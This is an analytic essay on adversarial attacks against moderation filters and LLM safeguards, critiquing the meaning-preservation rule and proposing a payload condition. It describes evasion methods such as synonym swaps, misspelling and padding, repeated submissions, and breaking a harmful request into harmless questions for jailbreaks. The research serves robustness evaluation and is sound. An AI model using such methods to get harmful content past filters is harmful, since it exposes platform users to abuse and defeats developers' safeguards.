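# Why the meaning-preservation assumption misfits adversarial attacks on content safeguards

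## The rule that an attack must keep the meaning

A content safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop harmful content from being published or produced. Social networks, for instance, run moderation filters, which are classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that determine whether a user's text or images may reach other people. Companies that offer chatbots and other generative models use model safeguards to stop the model from giving its user harmful content. Developers may train the model itself to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training, or use a separate classifier to check the model's inputs or outputs.

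Some users try to get past these mechanisms. Research relevant to their attempts centres on the adversarial example, an input designed to make a machine learning system err. How worrying an example is depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Someone who can only post messages and see which ones appear is in a much weaker position than an engineer with a copy of the filter.

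For text, researchers have usually added the condition that an altered input counts as an attack only if it means the same as the original. This meaning-preservation rule has a sensible origin, and many published robustness figures depend on it.

### From images to text

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks grew out of work on images. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, well-chosen change to an image could make a classifier give a wrong answer. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of text attacks, gives the standard illustration. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig. After someone adds a faint layer of noise, it labels the photograph an airliner with very high confidence, even though the two versions look identical to a person.

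Changes to an image are easy to measure, so a researcher can cap the largest change to any pixel and treat every image under the cap as a fair test. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) lists similar measures for other media, such as decibels of distortion for sound. Text has no measure this convenient, because any edit to a sentence is visible and changing one letter ("now" to "not") can reverse its meaning.

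So researchers needed a stand-in for "looks the same", and TextAttack describes two. The first is that the new text looks almost like the original. Attacks of this kind typically add typos, many of which a spellchecker can undo. The second is that the new text means the same as the original, and these attacks usually swap words for synonyms. Most of the later audits deal with synonym attacks.

According to TextAttack, adversarial examples include both perturbations, which are changes to harmless inputs that the model already classifies correctly, and inputs designed from scratch. The TextAttack library handles only perturbations. Readers can easily miss this restriction because papers often use "adversarial example" for both.

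### The classic attack and the reason for the rule

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave the text attack a compact definition. Take a classifier F, a text x that F classifies correctly, and a score S(x, x′) for how similar two texts are. The attacker looks for an altered text x′ that satisfies both of these conditions:

F(x′) ≠ F(x)  and  S(x, x′) ≥ ε

An attack must change the classifier's label while keeping the similarity between the original text x and the altered text x′ at or above ε, a threshold the researcher sets beforehand. Morris writes the similarity condition as a constraint C(x, x′), which is true exactly when S(x, x′) ≥ ε. In the threat model of Jin and colleagues, the attacker cannot inspect the model but can submit texts and see the predicted label with a confidence score.

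One test of the TextFooler attack used a neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network labeled this review negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the label changed to positive. No human reader would take the new sentence for praise, so the new label is wrong. Across the film reviews in the test, which average 20 words, changing about 15% of the words cut the network's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%.

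The main measure of an attack is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated test. In one TextAttack example, a model misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack. The attack then succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%.

If an attack did not have to keep the meaning, an attacker could trivially change the label from negative to positive by replacing a bad review with a good one, and the classifier would have made no mistake. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the reason researchers rely on, which is that the correct output stays the same as long as the meaning does.

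The attack starts from a text x that the classifier gets right, so F(x) = y(x), where y(x) is the correct label of x. If x′ means the same as x, then y(x′) = y(x). So if the classifier's answer changes, F(x′) ≠ F(x), the new answer must be wrong, F(x′) ≠ y(x′). Nobody has to read x′ to establish this, because it has the same correct label as x. Paying people to label such variants would be slow and expensive, because TextFooler submitted 166 texts on average to attack a single short film review when the target was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

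There are exceptions, and Morris and colleagues mention one. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. For sentiment or toxicity, it seems reasonable to infer that the right answer stays the same if the meaning does.

Texts with the same meaning have the same label, but a text's meaning can change without changing its label. For example, if a reviewer replaces a complaint about the plot with a complaint about the acting, the review means something different but is still negative.

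### How software checks for meaning

Since the rule spares researchers the human labelling, they usually leave it to software to decide whether x′ complies.

The simplest check compares individual words. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and training places words with related uses near each other. The software compares two vectors u and v by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jin and colleagues drew replacements from the 50 nearest words above a minimum similarity of 0.7 and kept only those with the same part of speech. The later audits give a looser minimum of 0.5 for TextFooler. A sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns a whole sentence into one vector, so the software can compare x with x′ directly. For grammar and fluency, a rule-based checker such as LanguageTool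 can reject replacements that introduce errors, and a language model can reject words that are too improbable in their context.

These checks make attacks less effective. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence-level check, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%.

Morris and colleagues sorted the constraints into four types and illustrated them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Semantics constraints forbid changing the meaning, so replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" fails. Grammaticality constraints rule out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit how many characters may differ, which excludes heavy misspelling. Non-suspicion constraints require that a reader not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails this last test because, although it keeps the meaning, it is obviously out of place in a sonnet.

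They did not hold that every attacker faces all four. Someone trying to get a plagiarized paper past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated PDF know that somebody has altered the file and do not mind, so non-suspicion is irrelevant. The stated aim of the synonym attacks, however, included meaning, grammar and non-suspicion.

### What human readers made of the attacks

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered film reviews, and the results looked good. The human labels matched those for the originals 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1.

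Morris and colleagues got a much worse result from the same attack, and the wording of the question seems to explain much of the gap. People may well call two texts "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the threshold at 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack, averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's outputs, LanguageTool also found more grammatical errors than in the original text.

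One TextFooler example shows how changes in meaning can inflate an attack's success rate. The original review praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. The attack software recorded a success. But a film that is baffling and sappy arguably deserves a negative label, in which case BERT was right and the attack should not count as a success.

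They then rebuilt TextFooler with stricter settings. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, based on human ratings, and added a grammar check. The table gives the results against BERT. The last two datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, had no human ratings.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original settings | Meaning rating, strict settings | Attack success, original settings | Attack success, strict settings |
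|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On Yelp, even the strict version narrowly missed the threshold. The minimum word similarity accounted for most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews rose back to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check made almost no difference. Loose constraints had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had been reported to outperform GeneticAttack, but when both ran under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better.

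Adversarial attacks often change the meaning of the kind of text that moderation filters handle, as they do with film reviews. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, included two sets of tweets, one for offensive language and one for hate speech. Five annotators with native or near-native English scored pairs of original and altered texts from 1 to 4, and a pair with an average of at least 2.5 counted as having the same meaning. For TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the success rate on hate speech fell from 69.1% to 27.0% when only meaning-preserving attacks counted. It fell from 75.4% to 20.4% on offensive tweets, from 96.4% to 41.5% on film reviews, and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp. Herel and colleagues say that up to 70% of generated examples should be discarded, although their Yelp figures imply about 92%.

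The most drastic estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks by four methods do not preserve meaning. They did not get there by rating whole texts. Crowd workers rated individual word swaps on a seven-point scale, and the researchers extrapolated. If people accept a share q of an attack's swaps, and the attack changes i words with probability p(i), the chance that every swap in an attack is acceptable is roughly

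Σ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, with the surrounding words visible, q was 24%, so an attack with three swaps has a 0.24³, or about 1.4%, chance of passing. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that this is false, but they think the error makes the attacks look better than they are. Under the formula, a single bad swap also fails the whole text, which is a stricter test than asking a reader about the text as a whole.

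The estimates probably differ because some attacks change more words than others, and each extra swap is another chance to change the meaning. Going by the averages that Jin and colleagues report for BERT, an attack changes around three words in a short film review and around twenty in a Yelp review. In the data from Herel and colleagues, about 43% of successful attacks on film reviews pass human checking, compared with only 8% on Yelp. The Yelp figure is not far from the 4% that Hauser and colleagues estimate for TextFooler.

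*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which 378 participants were shown over 3,000 texts from three sentiment datasets, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The attacks therefore account for roughly 17 percentage points of mislabelling, and the rest is ordinary human disagreement with the dataset's labels. Participants suspected a computer's involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

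Labelling accuracy varied widely around this average. For two of the nine attacks, people chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance. For four others, including TextFooler, accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on the originals. Yet when participants compared TextFooler's versions with the originals side by side, they rated how well the meaning was kept at 2.47 on average, on a scale where 4 is a plain yes. As the one-way inference allows, many of these reviews had lost their meaning but kept their label, so the classifier's changed answer was still an error even though the attack had broken the rule.

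### Where the automatic checks go wrong

Part of the problem is that the candidate words are often not synonyms in context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 4,140 news texts altered by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Only 20.2% of the 26,600 swapped words were synonyms of the original word as used in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms of the word in another sense. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" when somebody recommends a course of action, but not when somebody recommends a film. Candidates chosen by word vectors were worse, with an average of only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense among the 30 nearest to a word.

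Sentence encoders are meant to catch these mistakes but often miss them. Herel and colleagues attribute this to training, since the encoders learn largely by predicting text from its context, and opposites appear in the same contexts. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 it gives "so good" and "so tasty". Herel and colleagues built another encoder from classifiers trained on labelled data. It scored the same pairs 0.63 and 0.95, and more of the attacks it let through passed human checks.

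Morris generalized the difficulty by noting that the similarity model S is itself a machine learning system, so it has adversarial examples of its own. He calls a text that gets past S without keeping the meaning a second-order adversarial example, and reserves "first-order" for texts that keep the meaning and make the classifier F err. In his illustration, F's task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The premise is that two bearded men sit side by side, and the original sentence, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. The altered sentence is "Two women are standing down", which F correctly labels a contradiction of the premise. But the encoder used as S puts the similarity of the original and altered sentences at 0.93, so a standard attack would record an error by F when S made the error.

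To see how common this is, Morris attacked the similarity models directly, looking for texts that S still accepted after he replaced at least three words with their opposites. He found some, but at any given threshold, ordinary attacks on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often. He took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine.

That result seems to conflict with the figure of 96% to 99% because the two measure different things. Morris compared how often two kinds of search succeed, not how much of an ordinary attack's output had lost its meaning. Text can also lose its meaning without a word being swapped for its opposite, as with "motorbike" and "ride". The human ratings are better evidence of how often attacks break the rule, and the second-order experiment is better evidence of why.

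### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks and newer readers have produced much the same results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports one of the worse results.

The 2025 paper reports one team's entry in a shared task, a contest in which several groups attack the same misinformation classifiers. Human raters found that 7% of the sampled texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These results are probably not typical. The team scored lowest in that round, and its sample came from one dataset and almost entirely from attacks on a classifier given extra training to resist them.

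*LBA* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o as the reader. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. Across five attacks, its label stayed consistent for only 61% to 66% of the altered reviews. On news topics the figures were higher, between 76% and 82% for three of the attacks. GPT-4o may itself be wrong about an altered text, which is the problem Morris described, but its results are similar to those from human readers.

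Newer evidence suggests that altered texts arouse less suspicion than earlier work found. For *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Altered texts averaged 2.42 and originals 2.05. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as suspicion, readers suspected only 27% of the altered texts, less than half the rate in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who had asked a yes-or-no question. Tonni and colleagues also compared the ratings with eleven automatic measures of similarity between original and altered text. These measures barely tracked suspicion, with the strongest correlation at −0.14.

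The rule is still current. *Evasion Attacks* (October 2026) lists meaning preservation, fluency and the validity of the changes among the things a test of text robustness must consider.

### Keeping the rule and needing the rule

The audits treat a loss of meaning as a defect in the attack. This is usually right when testing a sentiment classifier, because a review that the attack has made negative ought to get a negative label. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the right criteria depend on the threat model, and in their own argument they assume an attacker who needs human readers to take the text as genuine.

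Suppose a user rewrites a threatening post until a moderation filter lets it through, and the final version threatens a different person in different words. Because the meaning has changed, the attempt is invalid under the rule, and an audit would exclude it from the success rate. But the filter has still passed a threat. Anyone can confirm that by reading the final post alone, so the inherited label that justified the rule is no longer needed. The percentages above measure how often attacks keep the meaning, which bears on the quality of research examples, but they don't show whether someone intent on misuse has any reason to keep it.

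## What a misuse attacker has to keep instead

The user who rewrites a threatening post until it passes the filter can give up the original wording and even the original target, but has to keep the payload, the part of the content or output that makes the attack worthwhile. A recipe would pass the filter too, but the user would gain nothing by posting it. The payload is sometimes nearly the whole message but often much less, and for someone misusing a chatbot it need not be in the input at all.

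### Five action spaces

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers on defending classifiers against small changes to their inputs. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives an example drawn at random from the data and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers are in that position, and described five action spaces (sets of inputs that an attacker may submit). These differ in what the attacker must keep and in who chooses the starting point.

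| Action space | Who chooses the starting point | What the attacker must keep | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Not the attacker | Everything a person could notice | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Not the attacker | The content of that particular example | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look of a genuine input | Getting a banned visitor past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
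| Content-constrained input | The attacker | A payload of some kind | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which the attacker's change has to be indistinguishable from the original. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer. But if a subtle change fails, the attacker can try an obvious one. Defence papers often used the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants this result can knock the sign over.

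How much an attacker must keep depends largely on the people who see the input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with heavy cropping. An intruder trying to fool a camera in front of guards needs a disguise that looks like a real face. If there are no guards, the intruder can wear anything that fools the camera, and the attack becomes unconstrained. With malware, human perception may not matter, since the program only has to run and do its damage.

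The synonym attacks in the previous section make content-preserving changes, and often the result must also look unsuspicious. Someone who wants to post abuse is usually content-constrained instead, which means they can write any text as long as it is abusive.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. Jailbreaks are harder to place in the taxonomy because it describes inputs, while the content the attacker wants is in the output. The attacker can use any input to get it.

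### A particular message or any message

A limit on how much an attacker can change an input makes sense only if the attacker has to start from a given input. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a random malicious program and make only small edits, when they can write any program they like.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) had already drawn a similar distinction for spam in *The security of machine learning*. They describe a "shifty spammer" who disguises messages to get them past a filter. In a targeted attack, the spammer has one particular message to deliver, while in an indiscriminate attack the spammer will settle for any spam that gets through and can try variations on several campaigns to see which ones do. They treat these as two ends of a spectrum.

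The difference can be large even if nobody alters a word. Suppose a filter misses 5% of abusive posts and its errors are independent. A user who wants to publish one particular post has a 5% chance of getting it through, but a user who is happy with any abusive post can write 60 different ones. The chance that the filter misses at least one is then 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

Gilmer and colleagues call the simplest form of this the test set attack. The attacker submits unaltered examples and hopes for an ordinary error. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack because each made some ordinary errors. Many made more of them than the undefended model, which made the attack easier.

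Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He thought the share of inputs a model gets wrong is usually less important for security than whether attackers can easily find its errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Errors from small changes can therefore be dangerous even if the changed inputs almost never occur in ordinary data.

Platforms can also make repeated attempts harder. Barreno and colleagues note that an indiscriminate spammer has to avoid standing out by the number of trial messages, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social network might ban an account after its first violation. An attacker may therefore need many accounts to make the 60 attempts in the example above.

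The meaning-preservation rule fits an attacker with a particular message fairly well. Someone spreading a false rumour about a named person needs readers to receive that rumour and no other. In the taxonomy, attackers who must preserve content do not choose their starting point. But someone spreading a rumour may well have chosen theirs, so whether they would accept a substitute matters more. Even for this attacker, the rule is probably too strict, because the rumour can survive changes in tone or length that make the new text quite different from the old one.

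### Costs instead of distance limits

Many attackers are in the middle. They would accept a different message but mind some changes more than others. Two early papers on spam used costs to describe these preferences.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The spammer gains ΔU when a message that the filter would have blocked gets through, and changing the message from x to x′ costs W(x, x′). The spammer looks for the cheapest change that fools the filter, and makes it only if

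W(x, x′) < ΔU

So the spammer stops editing before the email becomes useless for selling the product. There is no fixed limit on how different x′ may be. Barreno and colleagues also note informally that a disguised message may generate fewer sales, which limits how much disguise is practical.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the attacker a cost a(x) for every possible message x. The attacker's problem is then to

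minimize a(x)  subject to  F(x) = pass

where F is the filter. In the version they studied most, the cost depends on b, the email that makes the best sales pitch:

a(x) = Σ cᵢ · |xᵢ − bᵢ|

Here xᵢ might record whether the message contains a certain word, and cᵢ is the cost of adding or removing that word. Lowd and Meek expect that removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. If every cᵢ is 1, the total cost is the number of changes, and the spammer minds every change equally. Using a limit on the number of changed words means assuming that all attackers are like this spammer.

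Suppose a spammer gains 10 points by getting a message through, loses 1 for each ordinary word changed, and loses 12 for removing the product's name. The spammer will change up to nine ordinary words but will never remove the name. A researcher who allows at most three changed words would wrongly exclude a five-word edit that the spammer would gladly make, and would wrongly count removing the name as a fair attack.

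The formula still resembles the meaning-preservation rule because it assumes that the best messages are the ones most similar to b. A completely new sales pitch might sell just as well, but it would get a high cost because nearly every word is different. Letting a(x) be any function removes this problem, but then somebody has to work out what each possible message is worth to the attacker. A spammer can at least count sales, but it is much less clear how to measure what a threat is worth.

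### Properties that depend on the input and properties that do not

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether it makes sense to limit an attacker's changes to an input depends on the property researchers want to secure. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct. Researchers therefore require the altered image to stay close to the original, so that it still shows a cat. For a chatbot, they want to prevent harmful content whatever the user types. There is no original prompt whose correct answer has to carry over, so Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit to put on the attacker's prompt.

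The table sets out both properties. S and ε are the similarity score and threshold from the previous section. M(x) is the model's output for the input x, H is 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it is not, and δ is the highest probability of harm that the developer will accept. If the model must never produce harmful content, δ is 0.

| | Local robustness | Bound over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | F(x′) = F(x) | Pr[H(M(x)) = 1] ≤ δ |
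| Where it must hold | For every tested x, and every x′ with S(x, x′) ≥ ε | For every x that a user can submit |

Researchers do not always distinguish these. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, observe that "robustness" often refers to the stability of a model's output under limited changes rather than to the model's ability to follow its developer's intentions. They add that most research on language models, including their own, looks for jailbreaks that people could use in practice and find in a reasonable time, rather than for the bound over all inputs.

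A moderation filter may seem to belong with the image classifier, since it should block some texts and pass others. But the correct answer depends only on the text that the user actually submits, and earlier drafts are irrelevant. If h(x) is 1 when the text x is itself harmful, the filter's safety property also covers every input:

h(x) = 1  ⟹  F(x) = block

An image classifier should also be right about every image. But Gilmer and colleagues describe the limit on changes as a way to reuse labels, much like the meaning-preservation rule for text. So Rando and colleagues' contrast seems to be partly about measurement. Jailbreak researchers have to judge the model's answer anyway, so an inherited label doesn't help them.

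The argument works best for content that is harmful no matter who asks for it. Rando and colleagues describe safety properties as context-dependent and often subjective, and the same paragraph may be harmful in one conversation and fine in another. H may therefore have to depend on the user's request as well as the answer. But this would be the request the user actually made, and nobody would have to compare it with an earlier version.

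### What successful and failed attacks show

Suppose researchers take a threat that a filter blocks and reword it so that it keeps its meaning and gets through. The new text is still a threat, so the filter has failed. A misuse attacker could submit the same text, because someone who doesn't have to preserve meaning can still choose to.

Even if the filter blocks every rewording of every threat in the test, the misuse attacker can write a threat that resembles none of them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes local robustness as the largest change in a model's output that any allowed change to a fixed input can cause. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad. A failed attack does not show how bad the worst case is, even among allowed changes, because the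 search may have missed something. It is even weaker evidence about changes that were not allowed. For example, nobody had broken one defence for a handwritten-digit classifier under the small-change limit it was built for, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background and left the digits legible.

The same reasoning provides a check on published results. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so Gilmer and colleagues conclude that an evaluation is incomplete if a defence appears to do better against the stronger attacker.

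However, a successful meaning-preserving attack is evidence of a safety problem only if the starting text is harmful and the rewording keeps the harm. An attack that gets a harmless post blocked exposes an error but lets nothing harmful through. Someone may have to read the reworded text to check that it is still harmful, since many of the attacks in the previous section changed the meaning. Researchers also often have full access to the model they attack, so they may find a weakness that an ordinary user could not.

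### A payload condition in place of the rule

If researchers drop the meaning-preservation rule without replacing it, attacking a moderation filter becomes trivial, since anybody can get harmless text through. Lowd and Meek formalize this. If a(x) is the same for every message, every message that passes is equally good. The attacker in their model starts with one message that passes, so has nothing left to do.

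Attacks on image classifiers become trivial in the same way, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues explain that researchers have used this as a sanity check. If a defence still appears to work when the attacker may submit anything, the researchers probably tested it incorrectly.

For a moderation filter, a successful misuse attack should therefore meet two conditions:

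F(x) = pass  and  P(x) = 1

P(x) is 1 if the text x contains the attacker's payload. It replaces the similarity condition, since there is no original to compare x with. P differs slightly from the harm label h, because a garbled threat may break the platform's rules without frightening anyone. h might be enough to test the filter alone, but testing whether misuse is worthwhile also requires P.

For a language model, the payload condition applies to the output, so it becomes P(M(x)) = 1. The attacker does not write the output, so free choice of input does not make the attack trivial. Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that even unconstrained attacks could not break language models without considerable manual effort. They say the old sanity check therefore does not carry over directly.

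Rando and colleagues mention a case that is still trivial, in which a user gives the model harmful text and asks it to repeat the text. The output is harmful, but the user already had it. For someone who wants dangerous instructions, P should require that the answer contain something useful that the user did not supply. Someone who only wants a screenshot to embarrass the developer might be satisfied with the repetition.

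An attacker can also spread a payload over several answers, and testers who judge each answer separately may find no harm in any of them. Some researchers argue that preventing jailbreaks may be easier than preventing errors in image classification, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless questions.

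The payload condition also takes more work to test than similarity does. Software can estimate how similar two texts are almost instantly, though often badly. Deciding whether a text threatens someone, or whether an answer would help a criminal, requires judgment, and the automated judges researchers use for this also have problems.

### When small-change robustness is necessary

Researchers who test robustness to small image changes can reply that they never meant their tests to be sufficient. Rando and colleagues accept much of this. They call such robustness a "necessary" but "not sufficient" condition, and they credit it with allowing researchers to compare methods. Typically, no pixel may change by more than 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Beyer and colleagues say such limits gave a precise measure of how hard an image classifier is to break. Language model researchers have not agreed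 on a comparable measure, so they usually rank models by how well they withstand a collection of existing attacks.

A perfectly safe filter, meaning one that blocks every harmful text, is necessarily robust to meaning-preserving changes to harmful texts. Any text that means the same as a threat is also a threat, so the filter blocks it too.

A filter can be perfectly safe without being robust around harmless texts. If changing one word of a harmless joke makes the filter block it, the filter is annoying to use but has not let anything harmful through. Robustness can even be a fault if the similarity score is unreliable. A sentence encoder may well give "I will hurt you" and "I won't hurt you" a high similarity score. A filter that treats them the same would count as robust by that measure but would be wrong about one of them.

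Some attacks also use inputs that no user could submit. Language models read text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, and some sequences cannot result from anything a person types. A model can be vulnerable to these sequences and still be safe from someone typing into a chat window. Beyer and colleagues count a sequence as admissible only if typed text can produce it, and they found that even widely used attack software often fails to filter out the impossible ones.

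A necessary condition is also not enough to rank safeguards. Suppose one filter misses 10% of new threats but blocks every rewording of the ones it recognizes, while another misses only 2% of new threats but sometimes lets through a rewording of one it recognizes. The first does better on a small-change test, but the second may do better against a user who keeps writing new threats.

Researchers need a clear test of success for a fair comparison, but the test does not have to involve meaning. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the user enters a certain hidden input. Researchers would know in advance that a successful input exists and could tell at once whether an attack had worked, and the attacker's text would not have to resemble any other text. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to an added passage of fixed length. They favour well-defined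 problems like these for scientific work, but accept that studies of real-world security may have to use vaguer ones. They want each paper to state which it is doing.

Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified tests may create a false sense of security. Their examples include simple rephrasings, found by people but missed by automatic attacks, that got past most leading language models of the time. Small changes to images were once a simplified test too. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the small-change limit in 2015 hoped that solving this easy-to-measure problem would help with others. By 2018, developers had essentially optimized the best defences for the measure itself, and these defences did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

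## Text moderation, where part of the meaning must reach a reader

Insults, false claims and sales pitches have an effect only if somebody reads them, so an attacker trying to get one through a moderation filter has to keep some of its meaning. But the part that matters may be only a few words, and the attacker can garble, replace or bury the rest.

### Putting the attacker's goals in order

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, ranked the goals of an attack by their importance to a real attacker. The most important are fooling the filter, keeping the "adversarial meaning" (their name for the payload), and submitting few texts to the filter in the process. Small changes and fluent writing matter less. Someone sending abuse wants it to arrive and be understood, and usually doesn't mind if the text looks odd.

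They also assumed a weaker attacker than most earlier researchers had. They consider it unrealistic that a hate speech filter would reveal its confidence score, so their attacker sees only whether a text passes. The attacker also needs no knowledge of machine learning.

Chen and colleagues still value fluency because spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. They give it up only when it conflicts with one of the first three goals. They also accept the older restrictions for other uses of adversarial examples, such as adding altered texts to a model's training data, where developers need texts of good quality.

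### Simple rules against academic attacks

Of the eleven earlier attack papers that Chen and colleagues list, only three used a dataset of fake news or hate speech. The rest relied on material such as film reviews. Chen and colleagues therefore assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering five security tasks. (A later set of jailbreak prompts has the same name.)

They trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and attacked it with five published methods and one of their own. Their own method imitates an ordinary user who misspells words and pads the text with harmless words. The table compares it with BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others to which BERT assigns a high probability in context. "Queries" means the average number of texts submitted to the classifier per attack.

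| Dataset | What the filter looks for | Average words | Simple rules: success | Simple rules: queries | BERT-Attack: success | BERT-Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Unreliable news | 500 | 7.2% | 300 | 7.0% | 3,967 |
| SATNews | Satirical news | 650 | 4.4% | 324 | 30.6% | 5,102 |
| Amazon-LB | Unverified reviews | 100 | 38.7% | 219 | 43.0% | 1,625 |
| CGFake | Computer-generated reviews | 67 | 97.2% | 37 | 94.6% | 400 |
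| HSOL | Hateful or offensive tweets | 14 | 72.4% | 18.5 | 56.8% | 139 |
| Jigsaw2018 | Toxic comments | 58 | 64.2% | 79 | 40.4% | 451 |
| Enron | Spam | 310 | 6.5% | 57 | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 310 | 1.1% | 60 | 2.2% | 4,336 |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 22 | 84.5% | 21 | 90.3% | 141 |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 29 | 82.0% | 53 | 92.4% | 306 |

TextFooler, the synonym attack that most of the audits examined, succeeded on only 10.4% of the HSOL tweets. But the simple rules had the highest success rate of all the methods on just four of the ten datasets, and on HSOL, DeepWordBug, an academic attack that misspells words, reached 85.4% at its stronger setting. The simple rules' clearest advantage over BERT-Attack is that they need fewer queries. BERT-Attack needed at least five times as many on every dataset.

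Nearly every attack failed on spam. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results on such tasks to the lack of confidence scores and to distinctive features that make the filters very accurate. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the simple rules fooled the filter for computer-generated reviews 97.2% of the time even though it was 99.1% accurate. Text length fits the pattern better. No attack succeeded more than 31% of the time on the four datasets whose texts average 300 words or more, perhaps because a long text contains many clues and the attacker has to disguise most of them.

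Every attack in the spam experiment was an attempt to disguise a particular message, so the result also provides little evidence about a spammer who is free to write a different email.

### Whether the abuse survived

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the harmful content remained by having three annotators compare altered texts with the originals. The annotators scored 100 pairs for each attack on each of two tasks, toxic text and fake reviews. A score of 2 meant the adversarial meaning was fully preserved, 1 meant the text was ambiguous, and 0 meant none of that meaning remained. The researchers did not collect scores for spam or misinformation.

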